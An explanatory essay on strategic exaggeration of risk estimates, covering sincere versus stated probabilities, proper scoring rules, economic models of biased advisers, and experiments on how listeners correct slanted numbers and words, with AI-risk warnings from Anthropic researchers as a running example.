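# Strategic exaggeration of risk estimates and how to detect it

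## What counts as exaggerating a risk, and why one number cannot show it

Strategic exaggeration of a risk means stating a higher probability of harm than one believes, in order to influence an audience. People who want action on a danger have an obvious incentive to exaggerate, since a 20% chance of disaster will get attention that a 2% chance may not. Scientists, campaigners, officials and company heads have all publicly estimated the risks of dangers such as epidemics, storms, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Their audiences know about the incentive, which makes it harder for honest speakers to be believed.

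A speaker's *sincere probability* is the chance they would privately give an event if only accuracy mattered, and their *stated probability* is the chance they announce. Strategic exaggeration is a gap between the two, regardless of the event's real chance. Someone who believes 5% and announces 20% has exaggerated even if the real chance is 30%. Someone who announces 20%, believes it, and is wrong by a factor of a hundred has made a possibly disastrous mistake but has not exaggerated in this sense.

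### Where a 20% can come from

Suppose a speaker says there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Such figures are common. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people were putting the odds of an AI catastrophe at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher".

People can sincerely give very high estimates of rare risks for ordinary reasons. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is nearer 1 in 14,000. Ed has no cause to promote and is trying to be modest, but his estimate is about 700 times too high.

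The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. (Superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave 1%.) In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward figures a person has just had in mind. The institute changed both the format and the examples, but the respondents had no audience to persuade in either survey, so they had no strategic reason to exaggerate.

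A *motivated belief* is harder to classify, because the speaker holds it sincerely but what they want to be true or useful has shaped it. AI safety researchers, titotal suggests, may be drawn to a high estimate because it means they are saving humanity rather than fixing software. Motives can also lower an estimate, as when someone avoids frightening information. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published figures for extreme dangers, including two estimates of the chance that research on enhanced flu viruses would start a pandemic. One came from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who opposed the riskiest of these experiments, and the other from Ron Fouchier, who carried out such experiments. Both used the same simple model, but the estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Each side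 had a motive, but an outsider cannot tell from the size of the gap whether motive, method or honest judgement caused it.

The choice of whose estimate gets reported can also exaggerate a risk. If a hundred specialists hold sincere views between 0.1% and 20%, and a reporter calls the one at 20%, the public hears 20% even though nobody has lied. Beard and colleagues found something similar in research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation), where authors often repeat weakly supported figures when better-supported ones exist. For example, one widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists regard it as pessimistic. Beard and colleagues also note that people seem to agree more readily with one famous person's judgement than with a group's pooled judgement.

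*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when decision makers estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the options whose estimates err upwards are the most likely to be picked. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives the size of the effect when all the options are really worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The top estimate is too high by about 0.85 on average with three options, and by about 2 with thirty.

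When analysts rank dangers, the highest estimate tends to be too high, as it does when they rank investments. Suppose three dangers each have a real chance of 5%, and a method estimates each at either 1% or 9%, with equal odds. The method is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates will be 9% unless all three come out at 1%, which happens one time in eight. An analyst who reports only the greatest danger will therefore put it at 8% on average, when its real chance is 5%. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior judgement of how large such values usually are, which pulls the high ones down. The correction should be small if the dangers differ greatly and the errors are modest, and large if the dangers are similar and the errors are large. For unprecedented disasters it is hard to know which case applies, and Beard and colleagues point out that the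 choice of prior matters most where evidence is thin.

The last case is strategic exaggeration itself, in which the speaker believes 5% and says 20%. Speakers can also understate what they believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they soften for the press. Beard and colleagues mention that Martin Hellman, who wrote about nuclear war, openly chose his evidence so as not to appear "alarmist". A person who says 20% might therefore believe 5% or 30%.

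In each of these cases the listener hears "20%". The cases differ in what the speaker privately believes and how the figure reached the public, and the listener can see neither. Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens helps little. The chance that it won't happen is 95% if the true risk is 5%, and 80% if the true risk is 20%, so its absence favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.19 to 1. Even when a 20% estimate is honest and accurate, four warnings in five will be *false alarms*, meaning warnings that are not followed by the event. Statistical tests for inflated forecasts exist, but they need a long run of forecasts by the same person or office.

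### Scoring rules and the price of saying 20%

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will occur. Calibration describes a record of many forecasts, so a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of basic training will make most people's estimates of their own uncertainty reliable, and they complain that few people who publish subjective risk estimates report having had any.

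Calibration alone does not give a forecaster a reason to be honest, but *proper scoring rules* do. Under these rules, a forecaster expects the best score by stating their sincere probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

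Take the forecaster who believes 5%. By that forecaster's own lights, the event happens one time in twenty, so the expected scores are:

- for saying 20%: 0.05 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.038 = 0.070
- for saying 5%: 0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0451 + 0.0024 = 0.0475

A forecaster who believes a risk is 5% but says 20% makes their expected Brier score worse by 0.15², or 0.0225. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, shows that if q is the true belief and p is the stated probability, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p = q. Understating a risk by the same amount has the same effect, so a forecaster who believes 20% and says 5% also expects a score 0.0225 worse. Other proper scoring rules give different penalties. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability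 given to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believes 5% expects 0.292 for saying 20% and 0.199 for saying 5%.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score, but not always the actual one. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 20% scores 0.64 and an honest colleague who said 5% scores 0.9025. Lower is better, so the exaggerator looks like the better forecaster. The penalty also deters only people who care about their score. Speeches to a parliament aren't scored, and no one would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true. A speaker who gains more from moving an audience than from scoring well will exaggerate under any of these rules.

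A speaker may also have no single sincere probability to exaggerate. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the classical scoring rules assume a forecaster's belief is a single, precise probability distribution, but many people who worry about unprecedented dangers have no belief that exact. If a speaker sincerely puts a risk "somewhere between 1% and 20%", saying 20% doesn't misreport that belief, though the speaker may well pick that end of the range because it frightens people. Whether to call this strategic exaggeration is partly a matter of taste, since there is no one sincere number to compare with the stated one.

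### Raising alarm without raising the number

A speaker can also make an audience overestimate a danger without inflating a figure. The simplest way is to use a vague word such as "could", which is true even of a one-in-a-million chance. Such a word can also make it unclear what a nearby figure measures. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote in support that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that he personally thought it was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

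Other outlets then reported the number in different ways. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) applied the figure to "could", which read literally gives the probability that something is possible. Axios reported odds of more than 10% on human extinction within the decade. On the San Francisco site SFist, the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped both "more than" and "could", and the article's summary added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's quoted sentence. All three reports appeared on 9 September 2026. When a number seems inflated, a journalist may have changed it.

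Another way to exaggerate a risk is to present the worst case as the likely one. For example, a speaker describes at length an outcome they think is 5% likely and leaves out the other 95%. Beard and colleagues report Alexey Turchin's argument that people planning for AI safety should look at the earliest possible date for human-level AI, not the median forecast. As a planning rule, this is ordinary caution, like designing for the hundred-year flood, but it misleads when the audience mistakes the earliest date for the expected one.

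Or the speaker can drop a condition. Suppose a risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and the two are equally likely. The overall chance is 11%, and "20%" with the "if" removed nearly doubles it. Many published estimates are open to this. Beard and colleagues read risk assessments as generally assuming "business as usual", with people reducing the risk about as much as they do now, and they suspect that this overstates future danger because it misses new technology and new policy. (They allow that it may sometimes understate it, since economic development can make the world more fragile.)

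A scoring rule can penalize a speaker who leaves out a condition, but not one who exaggerates with a vague word or a vivid worst case, because those state no false probability. Suppose a speaker believes a risk is 11% overall and 20% under some condition, but reports 20% without mentioning the condition. By the speaker's own estimate, the expected Brier score is worse by 0.09², or 0.0081, though the speaker can always reply that the condition was understood.

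### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The most quoted remark on this subject is about omission. In an interview published in *Discover* magazine in October 1989, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including the doubts and caveats, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate. He argued that this takes public support, which means media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said that each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest".

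His next sentence was "I hope that means being both."

In a 1996 letter to *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, Schneider reprinted the passage and complained that his critics almost always left out that last line. The economist Julian Simon had gone further in the newsletter's March issue, claiming Schneider had said that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue was printed.

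Without the missing sentence, Schneider seems to recommend trading some honesty for effect, when he actually hoped that nobody would have to. The "we have to" is still awkward, because an audience that gets the scary scenario without the doubts will probably end up too alarmed, whatever the scientist hoped. Schneider said he had been objecting to soundbite journalism, and he suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing longer pieces for anyone who wants the caveats. He also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to separate the scientific questions of "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do", which is a choice about values. He does not suggest anywhere in the passage that scientists should state probabilities they don't believe.

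Seven years after the interview he was still defending himself against the charge. Speakers now try to answer it in advance. "This is not a marketing stunt", Coxon wrote in his resignation post, and Fortune quoted another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Listeners have no direct way to verify such assurances. Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if it costs the speaker nothing to make and listeners cannot check it, and formal models of speakers with a motive start from there. (Coxon did give up a job, which is a cost.)

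Listeners can judge the speaker. *Credibility* is how competent and honest a listener thinks the speaker is, and so how far the speaker's claims move the listener. *Motive attribution* is the listener's judgement about why the speaker believes or says something. Both affect how much the listener discounts a number. Suppose a listener is willing to adopt a speaker's real belief, but thinks that half the people who say 20% believe it and the other half believe 5%. The listener should then treat "20%" as 12.5%, which discounts a sincere speaker's estimate by 7.5 percentage points because other people exaggerate.

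The remaining questions are whether audiences can tell an inflated number from a sincere one, and how much the suspicion of exaggeration harms a speaker, whether or not it is deserved. Most of the relevant experiments vary a speaker's advocacy, tone or apparent motive, and few vary exaggeration itself, so the interpretation of each result depends on what the researchers changed.

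## Models of speakers with a motive

A listener who hears "20%" and treats it as 12.5% has guessed how many speakers exaggerate and by how much. Economists have built models that start from the speaker's motive and derive any exaggeration from it. The modeller gives the speaker private knowledge and a reason to sway the listener, then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither person would gain by changing only their own. The models contain no data about real speakers, and their results depend heavily on two assumptions: whether the listener knows the speaker's motive, and how much the speaker loses by making a false statement.

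### Cheap talk, where a known bias makes messages coarse

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the founding model. A better-informed speaker sends a cheap-talk message to a listener, who then does something that affects them both.

In a standard example of the model, which fits risk estimates well, the speaker knows a probability between 0 and 100%, and the listener starts out thinking all values equally likely. The listener wants to act on the correct figure, but the speaker wants them to act as if the risk were ten percentage points higher. Each knows what the other wants.

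A speaker with a motive to exaggerate can't credibly report an exact number. If the listener accepted the number as accurate, a speaker who thought the risk was 20% would say 30%. The listener would expect this and subtract ten points, so the speaker would say 40%, and so on without end.

A speaker who wants the listener to act on a figure 10 points above what the speaker believes can still be believed if the message is rough. Suppose the speaker says only whether the risk is below or above 30%, and the listener acts on the middle of the range, which is 15% after "below" and 65% after "above". A speaker who believes the risk is exactly 30% wants the listener to act on 40%, which is equally far from both, so they have no preference. Someone who believes 20% wants 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so they prefer to say "below". Nobody has a reason to misreport, so the listener can believe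 the message. Crawford and Sobel prove that communication in their model always takes this form, with the speaker in effect reporting only which interval the truth lies in.

The speaker can use at most two intervals with a ten-point bias and at most seven with a one-point bias. With a bias of 25 points or more, the listener learns nothing. Each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so a speaker biased towards alarm is least precise about the highest risks.

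In this model, a speaker's known motive makes the message less informative but does not mislead listeners on average. The choice of words is also arbitrary, so "catastrophic" does no harm if everyone understands it to mean "above 30%". Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, object that this is hard to reconcile with cases such as stock analysts, whose overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors.

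### Inflated language, where only the credulous are misled

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani add listeners who believe whatever they hear. In their simplest example, the speaker cares about the audience's average response and overstates the risk by the bias divided by the credulous share of the audience. Suppose the speaker believes the risk is 20%, wants people on average to act on 30%, and half the audience is credulous. The bias is 10 points, so the speaker overstates by 20 points and says 40%. Credulous listeners act on 40%, while wary listeners use the formula to infer the speaker's belief and act on 20%, so the average is the 30% the speaker wanted.

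If only a quarter are credulous, the speaker says 60%, and the average is again 30%. The speaker exaggerates more when fewer people are credulous, because each of them has to be misled further to move the average by the same amount. This does not harm the wary, but it harms each credulous person more as their share shrinks.

The formula assumes a scale with no upper limit, but probabilities stop at 100%. If a quarter of the audience is credulous, a speaker who believes the risk is above 60% would have to announce a figure above 100%. The formula is better suited to forecasts of deaths or degrees of warming.

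Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, works with a scale that does have a top, and makes lying costly instead of making listeners credulous. The cost may come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a plain dislike of lying, and it grows faster than the size of the lie. Take the same ten-point bias, and suppose that a lie of ten points bothers the speaker as much as a listener who acts ten points away from the speaker's target. Kartik's formulas then give these results:

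- a speaker who believes 5% says 12%
- a speaker who believes 20% says 29%
- a speaker who believes 50% says 60%
- everyone who believes more than about 86% says 100%

If the penalty for lying is halved, the speaker who believes 20% says 37%, and everyone who believes more than about 76% says 100%. As the penalty becomes very large, stated probabilities approach what speakers believe.

The listener expects the speaker to exaggerate and converts "29%" back to 20%. Exaggerating therefore gains the speaker nothing, but stopping would leave the speaker worse off, because the listener would take an honest "20%" to mean about 11%. At the top of the scale, the listener can't recover the speaker's belief, since speakers who believe 87% and 99% make the same claim.

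In these models all speakers exaggerate strategically, but they mislead few people. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying only by the accepted meaning of the words and deception by how the audience interprets them, so a lie need not deceive and a speaker can deceive without lying. By these definitions, the speaker who says 29% and expects the listener to interpret it as 20% is lying but not deceiving anyone.

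When speakers in Kartik's model can give a range or stay silent, the listener assumes the least alarming value that the words allow, so "between 1% and 20%" counts as 1%, because anyone with stronger evidence would have said so. This is hard on a speaker whose sincere belief is that imprecise. Real listeners may be less rigorous. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) found that when statements could be vague but not false, people were less sceptical if scepticism led to a conclusion they disliked.

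### When the listener is unsure about the motive

In the models so far, the listener knows what the speaker wants. More often, listeners wonder whether a speaker is honest or is a campaigner who exaggerates. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is 80% likely to be honest and a risk is 20% likely to be high. Honest speakers raise an alarm only if the risk is high, while exaggerators always raise one. Now suppose the speaker raises an alarm.

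In 100 such cases, we would expect 80 honest speakers and 20 exaggerators. The honest speakers raise an alarm only in the 16 cases where the risk is high. The exaggerators raise an alarm every time, though the risk is high in only 4 of their cases. Of the 36 alarms, 20 (56%) come when the risk is high, and 16 (44%) come from honest speakers.

The alarm has made the listener much more worried about the risk and much less trusting of the speaker, and both changes are reasonable. An honest speaker loses as much trust as an exaggerator because both said the same thing.

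If the risk then proves high, only the 20 high-risk alarms remain possible. Honest speakers raised 16 of them, so trust returns to 80%. If the risk proves low, trust falls to zero, because in this example an honest speaker never raises a false alarm. That is too strict for most real dangers. If honest speakers wrongly raise an alarm in 10% of low-risk cases, the figures change:

| | Honest speakers never err | Honest speakers err in 10% of low-risk cases |
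|---|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is high, after the alarm | 56% | 47% |
| Belief that the speaker is honest, after the alarm | 44% | 53% |
| Belief in honesty if the risk proves high | 80% | 80% |
| Belief in honesty if the risk proves low | 0% | 29% |

A listener who allows for honest mistakes finds an alarm less convincing, but loses less trust in the speaker if the alarm proves false. Even so, one false alarm makes the next much less convincing. If the same speaker, now trusted at 29%, raises an alarm about another risk that the listener thinks is 20% likely to be high, the listener's belief rises only to 25%, compared with 47% after the first alarm.

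### Why an honest adviser might understate

In that example, honest speakers say what they see, whatever the consequences for themselves. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) asks what happens when they care about being believed next time. One case is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to look soft on communism.

The model has two rounds. In each, a risk is equally likely to be high or low, and an adviser gets an imperfect signal of which and reports "high" or "low". The listener acts, and then everyone learns the truth. An honest adviser wants what the listener wants, while a biased one always wants more action. The listener doesn't know which kind is speaking, so they give more weight to advice in the second round if the adviser seemed honest in the first.

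Suppose a listener is initially 80% sure that an adviser is honest. Honest advisers report signals that are right three times in four, and biased advisers always say "high". By Morris's formulas, trust rises to 100% if the adviser says "low", since no biased adviser would say it. After a "high" report, trust falls to 50% if the report was wrong and to 75% if it was right. Trust falls even after a correct report because honest advisers miss a quarter of the high risks and biased advisers miss none.

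An honest adviser who sees signs of danger therefore has a reason to keep quiet, to protect the credibility of their later advice. They will do so if they care enough about the later decision. Honest alarms then become rarer, which makes any alarm look more suspicious, so even biased advisers gain little by raising one. Morris proves that when the later decision matters enough, the first round of advice conveys no information.

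With the numbers above, an honest adviser who cares only about the quality of the two decisions will report danger truthfully unless the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first. Reporting "low" against the evidence does great harm now, while the trust lost by reporting danger does only modest harm later. So if honest people often understate dangers that they think are grave, they probably have other reasons as well, such as protecting their jobs and standing. Morris notes that the first-round argument holds whatever the adviser's reason for caring about reputation.

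The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the listener suspects. An adviser who might seem alarmist has a reason to understate the risk. By the same logic, a company scientist who might seem an apologist has a reason to overstate it. If listeners suspect both biases equally and there are only two possible reports, an honest adviser can tell the truth. Morris adds that with a wider choice of reports, advisers would choose ones near the middle.

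In Morris's model, concern for reputation also makes biased advisers behave better and helps listeners learn whom to trust. Either benefit may outweigh the honest adviser's silence, so Morris does not conclude that listeners should ignore reputation. The result also assumes that the information can't be verified and that the adviser isn't paid for accuracy. Historians of science have argued that climate scientists tend to understate risks, though concern for reputation is only one possible explanation.

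Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found a different reason to understate in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers are unsure only of a news outlet's quality, not its motives, and they judge that quality partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is high and a 50% chance that the speaker is an expert, who is always right, rather than an amateur, who is right 60% of the time. Both kinds of speaker report honestly. The expert says "high" 20% of the time and the amateur 44% of the time, because most of the amateur's "high" reports are mistakes. Hearing "high" lowers the listener's probability that the speaker is an expert from 50% to 31%, and hearing "low" raises it to 59%.

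The surprising claim damages the speaker's reputation because surprising claims are more often wrong, so a mediocre outlet that wants to look good will shade its reports towards what readers expect. The problem is smaller when readers can check the claim against what happens. If the risk in the example does prove high, the belief that the speaker is an expert rises to 63%, well above where it started. This does little to help people who warn of disasters that may be decades away.

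### The climate experts whom nobody heeds

The most pessimistic of these models is in *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026, Tor Vergata University of Rome), where an expert who wants only the general good still cannot get a message across.

In one model, several people or countries each decide how much to pollute. Polluting benefits the polluter and harms everyone. An expert knows how severe the harm is, but the polluters know only the range of possibilities. Because each polluter considers only the harm to itself, while the expert considers the harm to everyone, the expert wants them to pollute less than they would choose to even if they knew the truth. The expert therefore has a reason to overstate the harm, and everyone knows this.

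Colo and Pommey prove that, under mild technical conditions, communication fails completely whenever the harm each person expects is no greater than the lowest possible harm multiplied by the number of people. For example, suppose the harm to each person lies between 1 and 10 on some scale, with all values equally likely, so that people expect 5.5. With six people, even the lowest possible harm adds up to 6, so an expert who knows the harm is that low still wants people to worry more than they do. An expert who always wants people to worry more cannot say anything informative.

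The proof depends on the lowest level of harm that people consider possible. If that level is zero, multiplying it by any number still gives zero, so the condition for total failure of communication never holds. A listener who thinks a danger might be imaginary is therefore easier to inform than one who is sure it is at least moderately bad. But communication still suffers when the harm might be zero, because as the number of people grows, the expert can credibly distinguish only between the milder possibilities.

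When some people are more exposed to the harm than others, an expert who sides with the most exposed is more likely to be believed than one who weighs everyone equally. Colo and Pommey suggest that who sits on a climate panel therefore affects whether people listen to it, as well as whether it is fair.

Colo and Pommey believe that real climate experts tell the truth, and that audiences ignore them because of the situation they are in. But the listeners in their model are reasoning about an expert who would mislead them for the common good. An expert who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to mislead them, and listeners who knew this could believe everything the expert said. Colo and Pommey reply that listeners cannot believe full disclosure if the expert cares even a little about the outcome as well as accuracy.

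They also leave out scientific reputation, rival experts and any way for the public to check claims. They think this fits the late 1980s and early 1990s, when ordinary observers could not yet see the warming that the climate scientist James Hansen had testified about to the US Senate in 1988. It fits less well now that people can see some of the predicted effects.

### Paying to be believed

A speaker who loses nothing by making a claim can try to make it more credible by giving something up. Economists use "burning money" for any public sacrifice whose only effect is to show that the speaker was willing to make it. Whether it persuades depends on what an exaggerator would gain by making the same sacrifice.

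A speaker with a ten-point bias who believes the risk is 60% wants the listener to act on 70%, and would give up a good deal to move them from 30% to 60%. If the same speaker believes 20%, they want the listener to act on 30% and would not want them at 60% even if it required no sacrifice. A willingness to make a sacrifice can therefore show which the speaker believes. This works much less well with someone who, like Morris's biased adviser, wants as much alarm as possible whatever the truth, because that person gains from being believed whether the risk is high or low. A resignation such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic is evidence of sincerity to the extent that someone who did not believe the warning would have been unwilling to resign. It is weaker evidence to people who expect the resigner to find a better job elsewhere.

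In a laboratory experiment, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that speakers preferred free messages to burning money. Speakers with the highest values to report began to burn money only when their interests were further from the listener's. Kartik's model of lying costs fitted the behaviour best.

Another approach is to penalize forecasts that turn out badly calibrated. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study a platform that gives customers probabilities and incurs a penalty for any mismatch between forecast and truth. When the penalty is low, its forecasts lie further from the truth and customers respond to them less. When the penalty is high, the platform does as well as if it could commit in advance to a forecasting policy. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and Shmaya suggest that speakers may already face such a penalty because they fear being contradicted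 by later evidence or simply dislike stating falsehoods.

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), the listener runs a calibration test on the speaker's record, takes the forecasts at face value if the speaker passes, and otherwise takes a default action. A speaker can exaggerate and still pass such a test. Suppose a forecaster knows which 30 of the next 100 days will have storms, and people evacuate when they hear 50% or more. The forecaster says "50%" on all 30 storm days and on 30 days they know will be calm, and "0%" on the other 40. Storms follow half of the 50% forecasts, so the record is perfectly calibrated, and people evacuate on 60 days instead of 30. The Brier score would be 0.15, against 0 for full honesty, but to an outsider that looks like limited skill.

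### Predictions that the evidence could contradict

Some of these models differ on how much an adviser is trusted after a warning comes true. In the worked example, trust returns exactly to its starting level. In Morris's model it ends slightly lower, and an adviser who gave false reassurance ends up more trusted than one who gave the warning. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model it ends higher. Their model concerns trust in the adviser's competence, while the other two concern trust in the adviser's honesty, so a survey would need to ask about competence and honesty separately, both before the warning and after the outcome.

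A second test is to tell some listeners about a speaker's motive. Wary listeners should correct for it fully and act on about the right figure, while credulous ones should still believe the speaker's number. Many real people will probably do something in between, and Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani allow for this by including listeners who discount the number too little. Exaggeration should grow as the credulous share of the audience shrinks and fall as penalties for inaccuracy rise. Honest speakers can be expected to understate risks to audiences that suspect alarmism and overstate them to audiences that suspect complacency.

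Colo and Pommey offer three predictions to distinguish their explanation from inattention and political bias. Experts should find it harder to be believed about global climate policy than about local pollution, even when the evidence is equally good. If the problem is large enough, even people who share the experts' politics should discount what they say. Listeners should respond more to signs that an expert shares their interests than to signs of competence.

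The worked example implies that people should respond less to a warning that follows a false alarm, though the drop should be smaller if they expect honest experts to make mistakes. If people already ignored experts entirely, as in the extreme form of Colo and Pommey's model, a false alarm could not reduce their response, so a measurable drop would be evidence that they had been listening.

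## Experiments on whether listeners can spot a slanted estimate

Researchers can tell a speaker how many coins are in a jar, reward the speaker for distorting the number, and measure how much of the distortion a listener believes. They can't do this with the risk of a pandemic, because nobody knows the true risk. Laboratory experiments with known quantities are therefore the most direct evidence on strategic exaggeration and on how well listeners correct for it.

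### What the message alone gives away

Psychologists who study lie detection usually give people true and false statements and ask which are which. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled this research in 2006 and found that people were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sorting honest speakers from exaggerators with 54% accuracy would hardly help someone judge a risk estimate. If half the people who say "20%" believe only 5% and the other half believe 20%, a listener should discount the claim to 12.5%. With 54% accuracy, the listener should treat it as 13.1% when the speaker seems honest and 11.9% when the speaker does not.

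The 54% figure is also a poor guide to how well listeners spot exaggerated probabilities. In lie-detection studies, each statement is either true or false, and the speaker knows which. A probability can be too high by a little or a lot, so the listener has to judge how much to lower it. A speaker who calls a risk "serious" may have said nothing false, and one whose motives have led them to believe their own inflated estimate is not lying.

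Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, measured how much senders distort their estimates. In April 2024 they recruited 1,000 US adults online, half as senders and half as receivers. Each sender saw a slider showing the share of red balls in a box of red and blue ones, then sent a receiver a message about the chance of drawing a red ball. Senders could choose whether to exaggerate. The receiver could win a bonus by guessing the chance correctly. In a third of cases, the sender was more likely to win a bonus if the receiver guessed accurately; in another third, if the receiver guessed high; and in the rest, if the receiver guessed low.

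Most experiments of this kind let the sender transmit only a number. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) points out that this assumes nothing is lost by reducing ordinary language to numbers. Thaler and colleagues had half of their senders prepare each message both as a number and as a word or phrase from a list of 13, such as "improbable" or "almost certain", and then choose which version they would rather send.

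Senders who gained from an accurate guess preferred words 14% of the time, compared with 35% for those who gained from a high guess and 40% for those who gained from a low one. A motive to persuade raised the use of words by 25 percentage points after controlling for differences between senders and between boxes.

The other half of the senders chose between a number and a ten-point range. They preferred the range 22% of the time when they gained from accuracy, and just over half the time when they gained from persuading. A range is still numerical, so its appeal probably lies in its imprecision. Someone who knows that the chance is 57% and says "60%" is lying, while "between 55% and 65%" is true and still pushes the listener's estimate up.

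To measure exaggeration in words, Thaler and colleagues asked participants what number each word suggested, with a bonus for coming close to the average answer. Most senders were honest with numbers, but fewer were honest with words. Those who gained from a high guess overstated the number by about 11 points on average, but the median overstatement was zero and the top 30% averaged 39 points. Only 26% overstated the chance by more than three points when using numbers, compared with 49% when using words.

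When senders had a motive to persuade, they slanted neither the word nor the number in 48% of cases, both in 22%, and only the word in 28%. Many seemed aware of the advantage of words, as 84% said that in real life they would prefer words to numbers "to make it easier to lie to someone".

The receivers believed most of what they heard. Their guesses were 22.7 points higher when the sender gained from a high guess than when the sender gained from a low one. The gap was 16 points when the message was a number and about 32 when it was a word. Receivers did notice that words told them less, but knowing that a message is vague doesn't tell the listener which way it is slanted. While 72% rated a number "very informative", 17% rated a word that way.

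Half of the receivers did not know what their sender stood to gain, and on average their guesses were statistically indistinguishable from the messages they received. They had little other information to use. Motives to push the estimate up and motives to push it down were equally common, so a message of "66%" from a sender whose motive was unknown might have been too high or too low.

Thaler and colleagues then repeated the experiment with experts, in a setting where exaggeration was possible in only one direction. They asked 145 social scientists, most in tenure-track posts, to tell 66 government policymakers how well certain real policies had worked. Published studies had found that these policies had effects of 1.2 to 13.8 percentage points. Some researchers gained if the policymaker guessed the effect accurately. The others had to imagine seeking a grant or the policymaker's attention,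 and gained if the guess was large.

The motive to persuade raised the researchers' use of words by 29 points (from 13% to 41% before adjustment). It also made their numbers 13% larger and their words, converted into numbers, 49% larger. They rarely used "enormous", but moved from words like "small" and "modest" to words like "considerable" and "substantial", which would be hard to call false. They also used words more when the true effect was small, which is when they had the most to gain from exaggerating.

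The policymakers knew that some of the researchers wanted to persuade them, but not which ones. Their guesses of a policy's effect were 22% larger when the researcher had a motive to persuade. Some gap was unavoidable, since a policymaker could not tell an honest "8 points" from an inflated one. The gap would have been smaller if the policymakers had distrusted all large claims more. They were guessing effect sizes, not probabilities of harm, though the results were similar for the chance of drawing a red ball.

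The University of Warwick's Policymakers Lab, which recruited the officials, advises experts to give numbers alongside words. That would help against senders who slant only their words, but not against those who also slant their numbers.

### Telling listeners about the motive

The economic models predict that wary listeners who know a speaker's motive will correct for it. Thaler and colleagues tested this by telling the other half of the receivers in the ball experiment what their sender stood to gain. When the message was a number, these receivers reduced the gap between messages from high-motive and low-motive senders by about four points, which could be chance. When it was a word, they made no detectable correction. In their December 2024 draft, Thaler and colleagues estimate that 79% of the persuasive effect remained after disclosure.

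This lost the receivers money. When the sender wanted a high guess, they would have done better to guess six points lower if the sender gave a number and 16 points lower if the sender used a word. The six-point correction is too large for the roughly three-quarters of senders who gave honest numbers and far too small for those who exaggerated by 39 points. A listener who knows the sender's motive can improve their average guess but still can't tell which senders are exaggerating.

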